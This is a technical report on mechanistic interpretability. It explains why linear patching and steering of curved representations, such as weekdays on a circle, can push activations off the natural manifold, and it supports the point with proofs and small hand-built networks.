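# Off-Manifold Activations from Linear Patching of Curved Representations

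## What linear patching does and what it assumes

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network runs, and they look in those numbers for recognisable quantities, such as whether a sentence contains a negation or which day of the week a question mentions. Linear patching is one of their main experimental tools. To test whether some of the numbers encode a quantity, a researcher pauses the network partway through an input, changes those numbers along a straight direction or within a flat subspace, lets the computation finish, and checks whether the output changes as expected. This can go wrong when the quantity lies along a curve, because a straight edit may then produce a state that no real input produces.

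### Activations, swaps and shifts

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position while processing an input. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the text is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Attention layers add information from other positions. The small feed-forward networks between them, called MLPs, work on one position at a time. *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (Işık, 2026) gives the example of an MLP that detects "Michael" and "Jordan" in the vector and adds a component for "plays basketball".

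If layers work by adding vectors, it is natural to treat an activation as a sum of parts and to exchange one part while leaving the rest alone. The parts that linear patching exchanges are subspaces: a subspace is a flat set of directions through the origin, such as a line or a plane. The exchange involves two runs of the network, the base (the run under edit) and the source (the run that supplies the new value):

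h' = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Here P is the projection onto the subspace, which keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and drops the rest. The edited activation h' matches the source inside the subspace and the base outside it. For example, if the base is (3, 1), the source is (5, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, then h' is (5, 1). The swap replaces the entire activation if the subspace is the whole space, and individual neurons if the subspace is spanned by their coordinate axes.

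The other edit is a shift:

h' = h + a·v

The vector v is fixed and the number a sets the strength. Usually v is the difference between two class averages, such as the average activation for Thursday minus the average for Monday. Starting from the Monday average and raising a from 0 to 1 traces the chord between the two averages. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes linear steering as interpolation between two endpoints. A shift applies the same displacement to every input, whereas the displacement in a swap depends on both runs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both edits within one theory, which specifies when a simple program over meaningful variables faithfully summarizes a complicated system.

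### Distributed alignment search

A swap needs a subspace, and there is no reason to expect the right one to line up with neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. The neurons hold

h1 = p·cos 20° − q·sin 20°
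h2 = p·sin 20° + q·cos 20°

and the network outputs "true" when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. Suppose the hypothesis is that the first neuron holds p. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap the first neuron. Now that p is 1, the output should be "true", but the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the network outputs "false". Turn the axes by 20 degrees and the two coordinates become exactly p and q, after which every such swap works. The network stored p and used it all along, so the failed swap was a false negative that came from the choice of axes.

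Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates the hunt for better axes. It goes as follows.

1. The researcher writes a small program that solves the task and picks a variable in it. One of the tasks that Geiger and colleagues used is (w = x) = (y = z): are two pairs of objects alike in being matched or mismatched? The program computes "w = x" and "y = z" and compares them.
2. The network processes a base and a source, and the researcher multiplies both activations at a chosen layer by a rotation matrix R.
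3. The first k coordinates of the rotated source overwrite those of the rotated base. The inverse of R turns the result back, and the network finishes its computation.
4. The program supplies the counterfactual answer, meaning the answer for the base input had the chosen variable taken its source value. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the network's output closer to that answer. The network's own weights stay frozen.
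5. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts.

In the notation above, P = R⁻¹DR, where D is a diagonal matrix with k ones followed by zeros. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, allow any invertible matrix in place of the rotation, but the swapped component still lies in a flat subspace.

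On the equality task, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer of a small network, compared with 0.60 for the best brute-force search over groups of neurons and about 0.50 for chance. The researcher must choose k, and a value that is too small can lower the score by itself, so a low IIA is evidence only against flat subspaces of the sizes and at the layers that the researcher tried. Boundless DAS, a variant introduced by Wu and colleagues in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), replaces the choice of k with a learned mask. DAS can also find apparent structure in random networks. When Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed at chance, IIA rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input, so a high IIA needs a control.

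### Decodable, represented, used

Researchers often conflate three claims about a variable. The first is that it is decodable, meaning that a separately trained predictor (a probe) can recover it from the activations. The second is that the activations represent it in a particular form, such as positions along a line or around a circle. The third is that the network uses it, so that changing it changes the output.

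*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that the small language model GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle, yet solved only 8 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". The circle is clearly present but does little for that task. How well a variable can be decoded also depends on how the researcher defines it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces were right 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

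The three claims share an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, best known as the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak one, which covers some. There are clear counterexamples to the strong version, while the weak one is hard to refute. The hypothesis justifies the edits because, if a feature is a single direction, adding or subtracting that direction directly controls the feature. For this reason, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the hypothesis the basis for steering vectors.

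Even for straight features, reading and editing are different operations. Park, Choe and Veitch proved that a linear probe and a steering vector can describe the same concept under a suitable measure of angles, but Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the last layer, while many experiments edit the middle ones. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain why the two should not be assumed interchangeable. If one axis of activation space is stretched by a factor of two, a steering vector's component along that axis doubles, while a probe's weight on it must halve to give the same reading. Both are lists of equal length, but the data alone do not show that one can serve as the other.

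Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, also found that storing features linearly can take fewer neurons than making them linearly readable. For a layer that must store m features, with at most k active at once, about k·log(m/k) neurons are enough to store them linearly if any decoder may read them. If the decoder must be linear, the number needed grows almost with the square of k. A network could therefore store features as directions that no linear probe can read accurately.

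### Weekdays on a circle

A representation is curved when the values of a variable trace a bent line or surface in activation space. The standard example is the days of the week, which lie in order around a circle, with Monday following Sunday. The circle lies in a two-dimensional plane within an activation space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If Monday is day 0, day d sits at (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)) in that plane. Engels and colleagues found this circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. They confirmed it in Llama 3 8B by plotting activations directly.

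This contradicts the linear representation hypothesis if the hypothesis says that every feature is one-dimensional. Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that one-dimensionality was never the important part. In his account, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and scaling makes them stronger, and a circle can satisfy both conditions.

A linear probe can decode a variable almost perfectly even when its values lie on a curve, such as this circle. Both coordinates in the plane of the circle are linear functions of the activation, so a probe can recover them. To tell the days apart, the probe can score each day by projecting the activation onto that day's direction. Thursday's activation scores 1 for Thursday, 0.62 for Wednesday and Friday, and less for the other days, so the correct day always gets the highest score.

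Moving along the circle is harder than reading from it, because it takes a rotation and adding a fixed vector only translates. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, shifting Monday halfway towards Thursday gives a point 0.22 from the centre, where no weekday is. The full shift reaches Thursday. Adding the same vector again should move three more days, to Sunday, but it gives a point 2.9 from the centre whose direction is still closest to Thursday's.

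A swap works better with the right subspace. Swapping the whole plane puts the source's day exactly on the circle, though it combines that day with whatever else the base activation contains. Swapping only one dimension can give a point off the circle. For example, with Monday as the base and Thursday as the source, swapping only the first coordinate gives the midpoint of the chord between Thursday and Friday.

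### What counts as off-manifold

The manifold is the curve or surface that activations from real inputs lie on or cluster near. Papers use "off-manifold" and similar terms in several senses, and an edit can be off-manifold in one sense but not in another.

In the broadest sense, an edited activation is off-manifold if no real input produces it. This sense matters most for the argument about patching, and it is the hardest to check because researchers see only a sample of inputs.

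Grant and colleagues call an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the set of activations that inputs of the intended class produce. By this definition, an edit meant to produce a Thursday activation is divergent if it produces a natural Friday activation instead, even though the network reaches that state every time it processes an ordinary sentence about Friday. On real models, they measure divergence more broadly, by comparing the full set of edited activations with the full set of natural ones.

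Other papers define off-manifold relative to a fitted shape. Wurgaft and colleagues compress activations to 64 dimensions, average them by answer and fit a smooth curve through the averages. They call points away from that curve off-manifold. Natural activations are sparse there, though a rare input might well produce one. Engels and colleagues use "off distribution" in a similar way, for interventions that place points in the weekday plane at radii from 0 to 2 instead of on the circle itself. Sarfati and colleagues, in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), define the manifold by the model's output. Their model predicts numbers with a bell-shaped spread, and the manifold consists of the activations that yield a bell curve of a fixed width. A straight shift from a mean of 300 towards one of 700 can leave that set, making the prediction at 500 far too spread out.

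Even a fitted curve can pass through regions of activation space that real text leaves empty. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B's activations on nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. After they subtracted the part of each activation that the preceding words contribute equally to all seven days, the activations formed seven clusters with a scatter of 0.23 ring radii, against 0.90 between neighbouring days, and the arcs between them were largely empty. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a weekday's activation towards a neighbouring day, which suggested a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but for explicit clock times it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved the activation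 about as far. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday on the fitted curve is on-manifold if the ring is continuous, but quite possibly unnatural if the days form separate clusters.

Without the subtraction, the scatter was 0.65 radii, because the preceding text shifts the entire ring. So an activation that is natural after one sentence may be unnatural after another, and a test that pools all contexts could miss the difference.

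### The assumption behind the inference

If the swap in a patching experiment produces the predicted answer, researchers usually conclude that the subspace carries the variable and that the network uses it. If it does not, they conclude that the variable is absent, unused or somewhere else. Both inferences assume that the network could reach the edited state without intervention. Grant and colleagues call this assumption fundamental and often untested. They prove that for natural sets of almost any shape, some coordinate swaps must produce states outside the set, and they cite experiments that multiply feature values by as much as 15. Outside the natural set, the later layers compute on values they were not trained to handle. These layers may produce the predicted answer through a circuit that is inactive on every real input, in which case the success is weak evidence about the normal mechanism.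 They may also produce the old answer or a strange one, even though the network represents the variable and relies on it when processing real text.

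## Proofs about which edits leave the natural set

Geometry alone determines whether an edit can leave the natural set, and for swaps the answer is exact. Grant and colleagues begin with a class whose natural activations fill a disc of radius r in two dimensions. A swap combines the first coordinate of one natural point with the second coordinate of another. If the disc is centred at the origin, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Swapping gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because its distance from the centre is r√2.

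Most swaps in a disc of radius r produce a point that is still inside it. If the first point is (u1, u2) and the second is (v1, v2), the edited point (u1, v2) is outside the disc only when u1² + v2² > r². For two points chosen uniformly at random from the disc, that happens about 9.5% of the time. Grant and colleagues' claim is therefore about exhaustive patching, where enough swaps must produce some points outside the set.

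### The closure theorem

The general result covers any nonempty set M of activations with d coordinates. M is closed under swaps if exchanging any group of coordinates between any two of its members always gives another member. For each coordinate i, let I_i be the projection of M onto that coordinate, meaning all the values that the coordinate takes somewhere in M. Grant and colleagues prove that

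M is closed under every coordinate swap if and only if M = I_1 × I_2 × … × I_d

The right-hand side is a Cartesian product, the set of all combinations of one value from each I_i. So every swap produces a point in the natural set only if each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the values of the others.

One direction of the proof is immediate. If M contains every combination, a swap only replaces some coordinates with values they already take elsewhere in M, so the result is another combination in M.

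The other direction uses swaps to build an arbitrary combination.

1. Choose any target (t1, …, td) with each ti in I_i. Because ti occurs somewhere in M, some member h(i) has ti as its i-th coordinate.
2. Start from h(1), whose first coordinate is already right.
3. Overwrite its second coordinate with that of h(2). M is closed, so the result is in M, and its first two coordinates are now t1 and t2.
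4. Carry on to coordinate d. Every step stays in M, and the last one gives the target.

M therefore contains every combination and nothing else, since each member is a combination of its own coordinates. The construction exchanges one coordinate at a time, so a set closed under all single-coordinate swaps is also closed under larger ones. (The source and base appear in the published proof in the opposite order from its definition of a swap, but this error affects only the notation.)

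As a corollary, any convex set that is closed under swaps must be a box with sides parallel to the axes, because the projection of a convex set onto each axis is an interval and a product of intervals is such a box. Balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes are therefore not closed under swaps.

In their main text, Grant and colleagues extend the claim to all manifold shapes other than boxes. That is too strong without convexity, because the four corners of a square are also closed under swaps, as is any rectangular grid of points. Connectedness is enough for the corollary, though, and is a weaker condition than convexity. If M is connected, so is each of its projections, and a connected set of numbers is an interval. Any connected set that is closed under swaps is therefore a box, and the only connected curves that are closed under swaps are straight segments parallel to an axis.

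### Swaps on a thin circle

The disc understates the problem for a variable such as the day of the week, whose values occupy only the rim. Put the source at angle a and the base at angle b on a circle of radius r, and swap the first coordinate:

h' = (r cos a, r sin b)
|h'|² = r²(cos²a + sin²b) = r²(1 + cos²a − cos²b)

The squared length ranges from 0 (source at 90°, base at 0°) to 2r² (source at 0°, base at 90°). When it is 0, the edited point is the centre of the circle, which has no angle. The squared length equals r² only if cos²a = cos²b, which requires the source to be at b, −b, 180° − b or 180° + b. For randomly chosen angles this has probability zero, so practically every swap moves the point off the circle, half of them inwards and half outwards.

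A swap can land on the circle but at the wrong point. With the base at 30° and the source at 210°, the result is at 150°, which is a natural state for a value that neither run had.

The same problem occurs when the natural states are separate clusters instead of a continuous ring. Seven evenly spaced weekdays give 42 ordered pairs of different days. With Monday on the first axis, swapping the first coordinate produces a point that matches no weekday for 36 of these pairs. In the other six, the two days have the same first coordinate, so the swap changes nothing.

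Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) give a way to measure the worst case in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*. They train image encoders towards "factorized support", their name for the product condition, by penalising the largest distance from any combination of coordinate values to the nearest actual point. In two dimensions a single swap can reach every combination, so the penalty is also the furthest a swap can land from the set, which is about 0.41r for the disc and r for the circle.

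### Swapping rotated subspaces

DAS swaps blocks of transformed coordinates. Grant and colleagues use one block for each variable in the hypothesised program, plus one for everything else. The theorem's proof also works with blocks in place of coordinates, so every block swap stays in the natural set if and only if each value of any block occurs with every combination of values of the other blocks.

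A typical experiment has two blocks, the swapped subspace and its complement. The two-block case also arises in communication complexity, the study of how much two parties must tell each other to compute something jointly. *Two-Party Function Computation on the Reconciled Data* (2017) uses the fact that a set of pairs is a rectangle if and only if, whenever it contains (x1, y1) and (x2, y2), it also contains (x1, y2).

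Swapping a block of coordinates can keep states in the natural set when swapping a single coordinate would not, because the values within a block can form any shape. For example, swapping the whole plane that contains a cylinder's circular cross-section keeps every state on the cylinder. Changing the axes also helps with some shapes. Single-coordinate swaps push some states out of a square standing on one corner, but not once the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. No change of axes works for a circle, because rotation leaves it unchanged and a general invertible matrix turns it into an ellipse, which is still a connected curve and not a segment. Whichever line in the circle's plane DAS selects, swapping only the component along that line will push some states off the circle.

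Engels and colleagues use a related test to decide whether a feature is truly multi-dimensional. They call a feature separable if some rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, and suggest latitude and longitude as a possible example. Independent parts occur in all combinations, so a researcher can swap either one without leaving the natural set. Engels and colleagues also count a feature as reducible if its parts never occur together, as in a code that gives each breed of dog its own axis. Swaps can fail in such a code even though nothing is curved. If a researcher copies the collie coordinate from a sentence about a collie into one about a terrier, both breeds are active at once.

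### When a swap stays natural

To see what a natural swap requires, split an activation into the part that depends on the variable and the part that depends on everything else about the input:

h = x(v) + y(w)

Here x(v) is the point on the curve for the value v, and w stands for the rest of the input. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, model the activations of an image generator in this form, as the content of a picture plus a position along a curve. With P again the projection onto the swapped subspace, and s and b for source and base, the swap gives

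h' = [P x(v_s) + (1 − P) x(v_b)] + [P y(w_s) + (1 − P) y(w_b)]

The first bracket equals x(v_s) for every pair of values only if the subspace contains every difference between two points on the variable's curve, which means it contains the whole curve up to a constant offset. If, in addition, y does not vary inside the subspace, the second bracket is y(w_b) and the edited activation is x(v_s) + y(w_b). This activation is natural if some real input combines the source's value of the variable with everything else in the base. The second condition is therefore that the variable combines freely with what the swap leaves in place. If y does vary inside the subspace, the swap also copies those other features from the source, and the variable and those features together must combine freely with the remainder.

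The first condition fails when the subspace is too small, as in the swap of one coordinate of a circle, or when it is tilted. For an example of tilt, let a circle of radius 1 lie in the plane of axes 1 and 2, and let the swapped plane contain axis 1 but lean 20 degrees from axis 2 towards axis 3. With the base at (0, −1, 0) and the source at (0, 1, 0), the swap gives (0, 0.77, 0.64), which is well outside the circle's plane. The component of the edited activation in the circle's plane still points towards the source's value. If later layers depend only on that direction, the network gives the expected answer and the tilt does not lower IIA.

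Correlated factors can still satisfy the second condition. Roth and colleagues give the example of animal pictures in which cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand. A cow on sand is rare but possible, so animal and background still combine freely. Independence is therefore sufficient for free combination but not necessary. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) derives the same product shape from causal assumptions. Under these assumptions, variables that do not affect each other combine freely even if a hidden common cause correlates them, provided that the common cause makes no combination impossible.

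The main obstacle is impossible combinations of values, which arise easily when one variable determines another. Suppose a network stores the weekday on a circle and, along a separate direction, whether the day falls on a weekend. Patching the component in the circle's plane from a Saturday sentence into a Tuesday sentence produces an activation that encodes Saturday as a working day. The same happens with any other quantity that the network has already computed from the weekday and stored outside the plane.

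The researcher can add the weekend direction to the subspace, then the next such direction, until the patch swaps the entire activation. The new vector at that token position is then natural because the source run produced it, but a successful patch no longer shows which part of the activation carries the variable. The other positions also still hold activations from the base run. The theorem applies again if we treat each position as a block, so the layer as a whole may be in a state that no text produces.

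Another option is to choose the pairs more carefully, since the theorem concerns all pairs and some may be fine. To keep swapped activations near the natural ones, Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, draw each source from the ten prompts closest to the base in output margin and in how much each layer contributes to the output. Their idealised swap assumes that a component varies independently of the rest of the network, and the error bound they prove grows with the actual dependence. Matching makes clashes less likely, but it cannot make a combination natural if no input produces it.

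### Shifts and chords

If the set of natural activations is a box, every swap gives another natural activation. Adding a fixed non-zero vector v, however, takes at least some activations out of any bounded set. Otherwise one could add v repeatedly without leaving the set, which is impossible because the result eventually exceeds any bound. A shift can at most carry one class of activations onto another.

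On a circle, moving from angle a to angle b takes the displacement

r(cos b − cos a, sin b − sin a)

The length of the displacement between two points on a circle depends only on the gap between their angles, but its direction also depends on where the move starts. Butt and colleagues note that moving from Monday to Tuesday therefore takes a different displacement than moving from Thursday to Friday.

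A shift that carries a to b keeps at most two points of the circle on the circle. One is a, and the other is the point opposite b. The shift carries that second point to the one opposite a, which moves the variable backwards by the amount it was supposed to advance.

The same reasoning applies to any path. If γ(z) is the point at position z, moving forward by α requires a displacement of γ(z + α) − γ(z). Butt and colleagues point out that for a straight path, γ(z) = c + zw, this displacement is αw from every starting position. Conversely, a continuous path must be straight if the displacement never depends on the starting position. To test whether real paths are straight, they prompted the image generator FLUX.1 for five ordered stages of an attribute, such as hair from straight to coily. The three middle stages lay off the line between the two ends.

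How far a shift lands from the natural set depends on the curvature and the size of the step. A step of length s along the tangent to a circle of radius r ends √(r² + s²) − r outside it. For small steps this distance is about s²/(2r), so doubling the step quadruples it and doubling the curvature, 1/r, doubles it. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports a similar trend in simulations on high-dimensional surfaces with adjustable curvature. Stronger linear steering deviated further from the surface's local tangent space, and at high curvature it deviated about three times as much as a steering method that follows a curve.

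Smaller steps towards a known target do not avoid the problem, because the chord between two points of a circle runs through the interior. With an angle g between the points, the squared length at a fraction t of the way across is

r²[1 − 4t(1 − t) sin²(g/2)]

This is below r² everywhere between the ends. The midpoint is 0.90r from the centre for neighbouring weekdays and at the centre for opposite points of the circle. To stay on the curve, Wurgaft and colleagues interpolate the position along a fitted curve and convert each position back into an activation. On a circle, this means interpolating the angle.

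The ends of the chord may be unnatural too, since researchers usually take them from class averages, and the average of different points on a circle always lies inside it. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced, the average of Monday to Friday is 0.36r from the centre and that of Saturday and Sunday is 0.90r. Subtracting the weekend average from the working-day average and adding the result to Saturday, to turn it into a working day, gives a point 0.56r from the centre.

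### Leaving the set without changing the output

These proofs concern only where the edited activation lies. They involve none of the layers that process it afterwards, so they cannot show that the output changes. Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null-space as the set of displacements v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in a chosen set of activations

where ψ is the rest of the network. The simplest case is a next layer that multiplies the activation by a matrix W, with Wv = 0. An edit can travel any distance in such a direction without affecting the output. Grant and colleagues add that it may still matter for a claim about the steps inside ψ, since intermediate values can change even when the final answer does not.

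They also describe a harmless violation of free combination, in which two variables rise and fall together but the later layers use only the sign of the second. For example, if the natural pairs are (2, 1) and (10, 3), replacing the 3 with the 1 gives (10, 1), which never occurs naturally. The sign is still positive, so the output is the same as for (10, 3).

The closure theorem also does not establish how far a swap moves an activation from the natural set, and the distance may be very small. If activations were spread evenly over a sphere in 4,096 dimensions, swapping half the coordinates between two of them would almost always produce a point off the sphere, but would typically change the length by only about 0.8%. Many transformers rescale activations to a standard length before each layer processes them, which would remove that difference. Even a larger distance does not reliably indicate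 harm. Liu and Chen (2026) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that common distance measures often fail to identify the edits that succeed through an abnormal mechanism.

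## Hand-built networks that show how an edit goes wrong

The effect of an unnatural activation depends on the layers that process it. In a network with a few hand-set weights, a reader can calculate each step from the edit to the output. The designer also chose the variables the network uses, so a failed edit cannot mean that the variable is missing. These examples show how an edit can go wrong, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

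### A seven-weekday reader

The first example is an illustration constructed for this report, not a published experiment. It puts the seven weekdays on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0 and the day k places later at 360k/7 degrees. Seven units, one for each day, process the two coordinates of the activation h. Unit k computes

ReLU(h·u_k − 0.7)

where u_k is that day's own point on the circle and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network answers with the day whose unit is most active. On a natural state exactly one unit fires, at 0.3, because the neighbouring days' scores of 0.62 fall below the threshold. The network therefore represents the weekday and uses it for every answer.

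For each of the 42 ordered pairs of different days, we overwrite the base's first coordinate with the source's. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should be the source's day each time. The table lists the answer counts. When a row covers two days, its count applies to each day separately.

| Base | Source's day | A third day | Base's day | Tie | No unit fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
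| Tuesday, Sunday | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday, Friday | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All 42 swaps | 12 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

For example, copying Friday's first coordinate into Tuesday gives (−0.90, 0.78), and the network outputs Thursday. Copying Tuesday's into Monday gives (0.62, 0), which is too close to the centre to activate any unit. Copying only the first coordinate succeeds in 12 of 42 cases, an IIA of 29%, while swapping the whole plane succeeds in all 42.

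The six swaps within mirror pairs (Tuesday and Sunday, Wednesday and Saturday, Thursday and Friday) stay on the circle and fail only because both days in a pair have the same value on the axis. The other 36 swaps leave the circle. Among these, copying from either day of a mirror pair, such as Thursday or Friday, gives the same edited point, so at most one of the two can produce the right answer. Even ideal later layers could therefore get only 21 of the 42 swaps right. This network gets 12 right, nine short of that limit, because of how its units respond to points off the circle.

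The second coordinate avoids the mirror problem because it has a different value for each of the seven days. Yet swapping it succeeds only 8 times. Six of those successes are the mirror pairs, where the swap lands exactly on the source's day. The other 36 swaps leave the circle, and only two of them succeed. The rest fail because the units' outputs depend on both coordinates, and the unswapped one still pushes them towards the base's day.

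The source's unit fires alone in only 4 of the 12 successful swaps of the first coordinate. In the other eight, a second unit also fires, a pattern that no natural state produces. This network ignores the second unit because it takes the most active one, but a network with further layers might not.

### Shifting and steering the same network

The vector from Monday to Tuesday, (−0.38, 0.78), should move any day forward by one. Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which has length 1.76 and is rotated 18 degrees backwards from Thursday. Thursday's unit is still the most active at 0.98, followed by Wednesday's at 0.77, and Friday's is inactive.

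The shift gives the right answer when the starting day is Monday or Tuesday, leaves Wednesday and Thursday unchanged, and turns Friday into Thursday. For Saturday and Sunday, it silences every unit. A researcher who tested the shift only on sentences about Monday would see none of these failures.

Steering from Monday to Thursday along the chord fails differently, because the middle of the chord is too close to the centre to activate any unit. Monday's unit stops firing 16% of the way across and Thursday's starts at 84%, while Tuesday's and Wednesday's never fire. Along the arc, at least one unit is always active, and the answers pass through Tuesday and Wednesday in order.

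Llama 3.1 8B resembles this network in one respect. When Gupta and colleagues moved the weekday activation at layer 2 steadily around a fitted ring, the output changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between, as if separate units were taking over from one another. Part of that pattern comes from the output scores of the weekday names, but a weaker version remained after the team removed those scores.

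The seven-unit network is less realistic in giving no answer well inside the ring, since real text can produce activations there. Gupta and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and found that the activation moved inwards as uncertainty grew. For days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. The network gives no answer in this region because of its threshold of 0.7. The threshold does not explain the wrong answers, because a network that has no threshold and picks the day with the highest score still gets only 14 of the 42 first-coordinate swaps right.

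### A right answer through a silent unit

The weekday network shows how an edit can fail although the variable is in use. Grant and colleagues built a circuit with the opposite problem: an edit succeeds through a unit that the network never normally uses. The activation h has four coordinates, and three units process it:

s = sum of the entries of ReLU(Wh + b)

W, row 1 = (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.5), b₁ = −0.5
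W, row 2 = (0, 1, 0, 0), b₂ = −0.5
W, row 3 = (1, 1, −1, −1), b₃ = 0

The circuit outputs "class A" if s is positive and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The class averages are (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the shift from B to A is their difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
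| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shift turns both B states into A, which would usually count as evidence that it acts on the variable the circuit uses. In case 1, however, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states in a given context but becomes active and affects the output after an edit.

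In case 2 the score comes from unit 1, which is also active on natural class-A states. But here the first two coordinates exactly cancel the bias, and the entire 0.25 comes from the fourth coordinate, which is zero in every natural A state. A B feature is therefore producing the A answer, and a check for newly active units would miss this. The reverse shift, from A to B, avoids this problem because it leaves all three units inactive, as they are on natural B states.

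Unit 3 sits exactly at its threshold on both A states, so a little noise would make it fire even without the shift. The example does not depend on this, because with a bias of −0.1, unit 3 would stay inactive under small amounts of noise and the shift would still drive it to 0.4 in case 1.

### What the projection argument shows

To confirm that the success came from leaving the natural set, Grant and colleagues project the shifted state onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of natural A states. After the projection, unit 3 is inactive and the answer is no longer A. They conclude that the original effect came from divergence, not from a mechanism within the manifold.

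The first part is right for case 1, since the score is 0 without unit 3. But the projection is a poor test of whether the circuit has a normal mechanism for the class. The hull is the segment between the two A states, and both shifted states project onto its midpoint, the class average. That average scores 0, so the circuit would answer B there however the activation was produced.

The average is also the only point of the hull that fails. At a fraction t of the way from the first A state to the second, the score is 0.25 − 0.5t up to the midpoint and t − 0.5 beyond it, so it is zero at the midpoint and positive everywhere else. The circuit recognises A by either of two features, and the average has half of each, which is too little to activate either unit. Projecting onto the hull has replaced one unnatural state with another, because the hull includes states that no input produces, and the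 midpoint is one of them.

A different edit, adding (1, 0, 0, 0) to the first B state, gives exactly the first A state, which scores 0.25 through unit 1. This confirms that the network uses the class. Projection onto the convex hull can therefore fail even when the network uses the class and a fixed shift can reach it by the normal route.

### Unused routes without a threshold

Hidden pathways do not need a ReLU. An earlier example by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, is a purely linear network that copies its input x to its output y:

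h = (x, 0, x)
y = 2h₂ + h₃

The input x reaches the output through the third coordinate. The first coordinate also contains x but has no connection to the output. The second would affect the output but is zero for every input. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 3, swapping the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives an edited activation of (2, 1, 1) and an output of 3, as predicted. Swapping only the first coordinate or only the second leaves the output at 1.

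The combined swap works because the first coordinate supplies a difference between the two runs and the second turns that difference into a change in the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected because no value along it changes the output. They call the second dormant, meaning that swapping in values that occur on real data has almost no effect, though other values can have a large one. To detect the problem, they suggest removing the disconnected part of a direction and swapping along the rest. If the effect disappears, the original swap's success depended on a difference that the network never uses.

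Distance from the natural states would not reveal the problem in this network, because the legitimate edit lands further off-manifold than the misleading one. The natural states form the line (x, 0, x). The misleading swap ends 1.22 from that line. Swapping the third coordinate, which actually carries the number, gives (1, 0, 3), which is 1.41 from the line.

Makelov and colleagues also concede that the labels are artificial in such a small network. Rotating the hidden layer makes the suspicious direction the one that carries the signal and turns the other two into a disconnected and dormant pair. They argue that the distinction has more substance in a transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

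In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, no coordinate is silent at all. The output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

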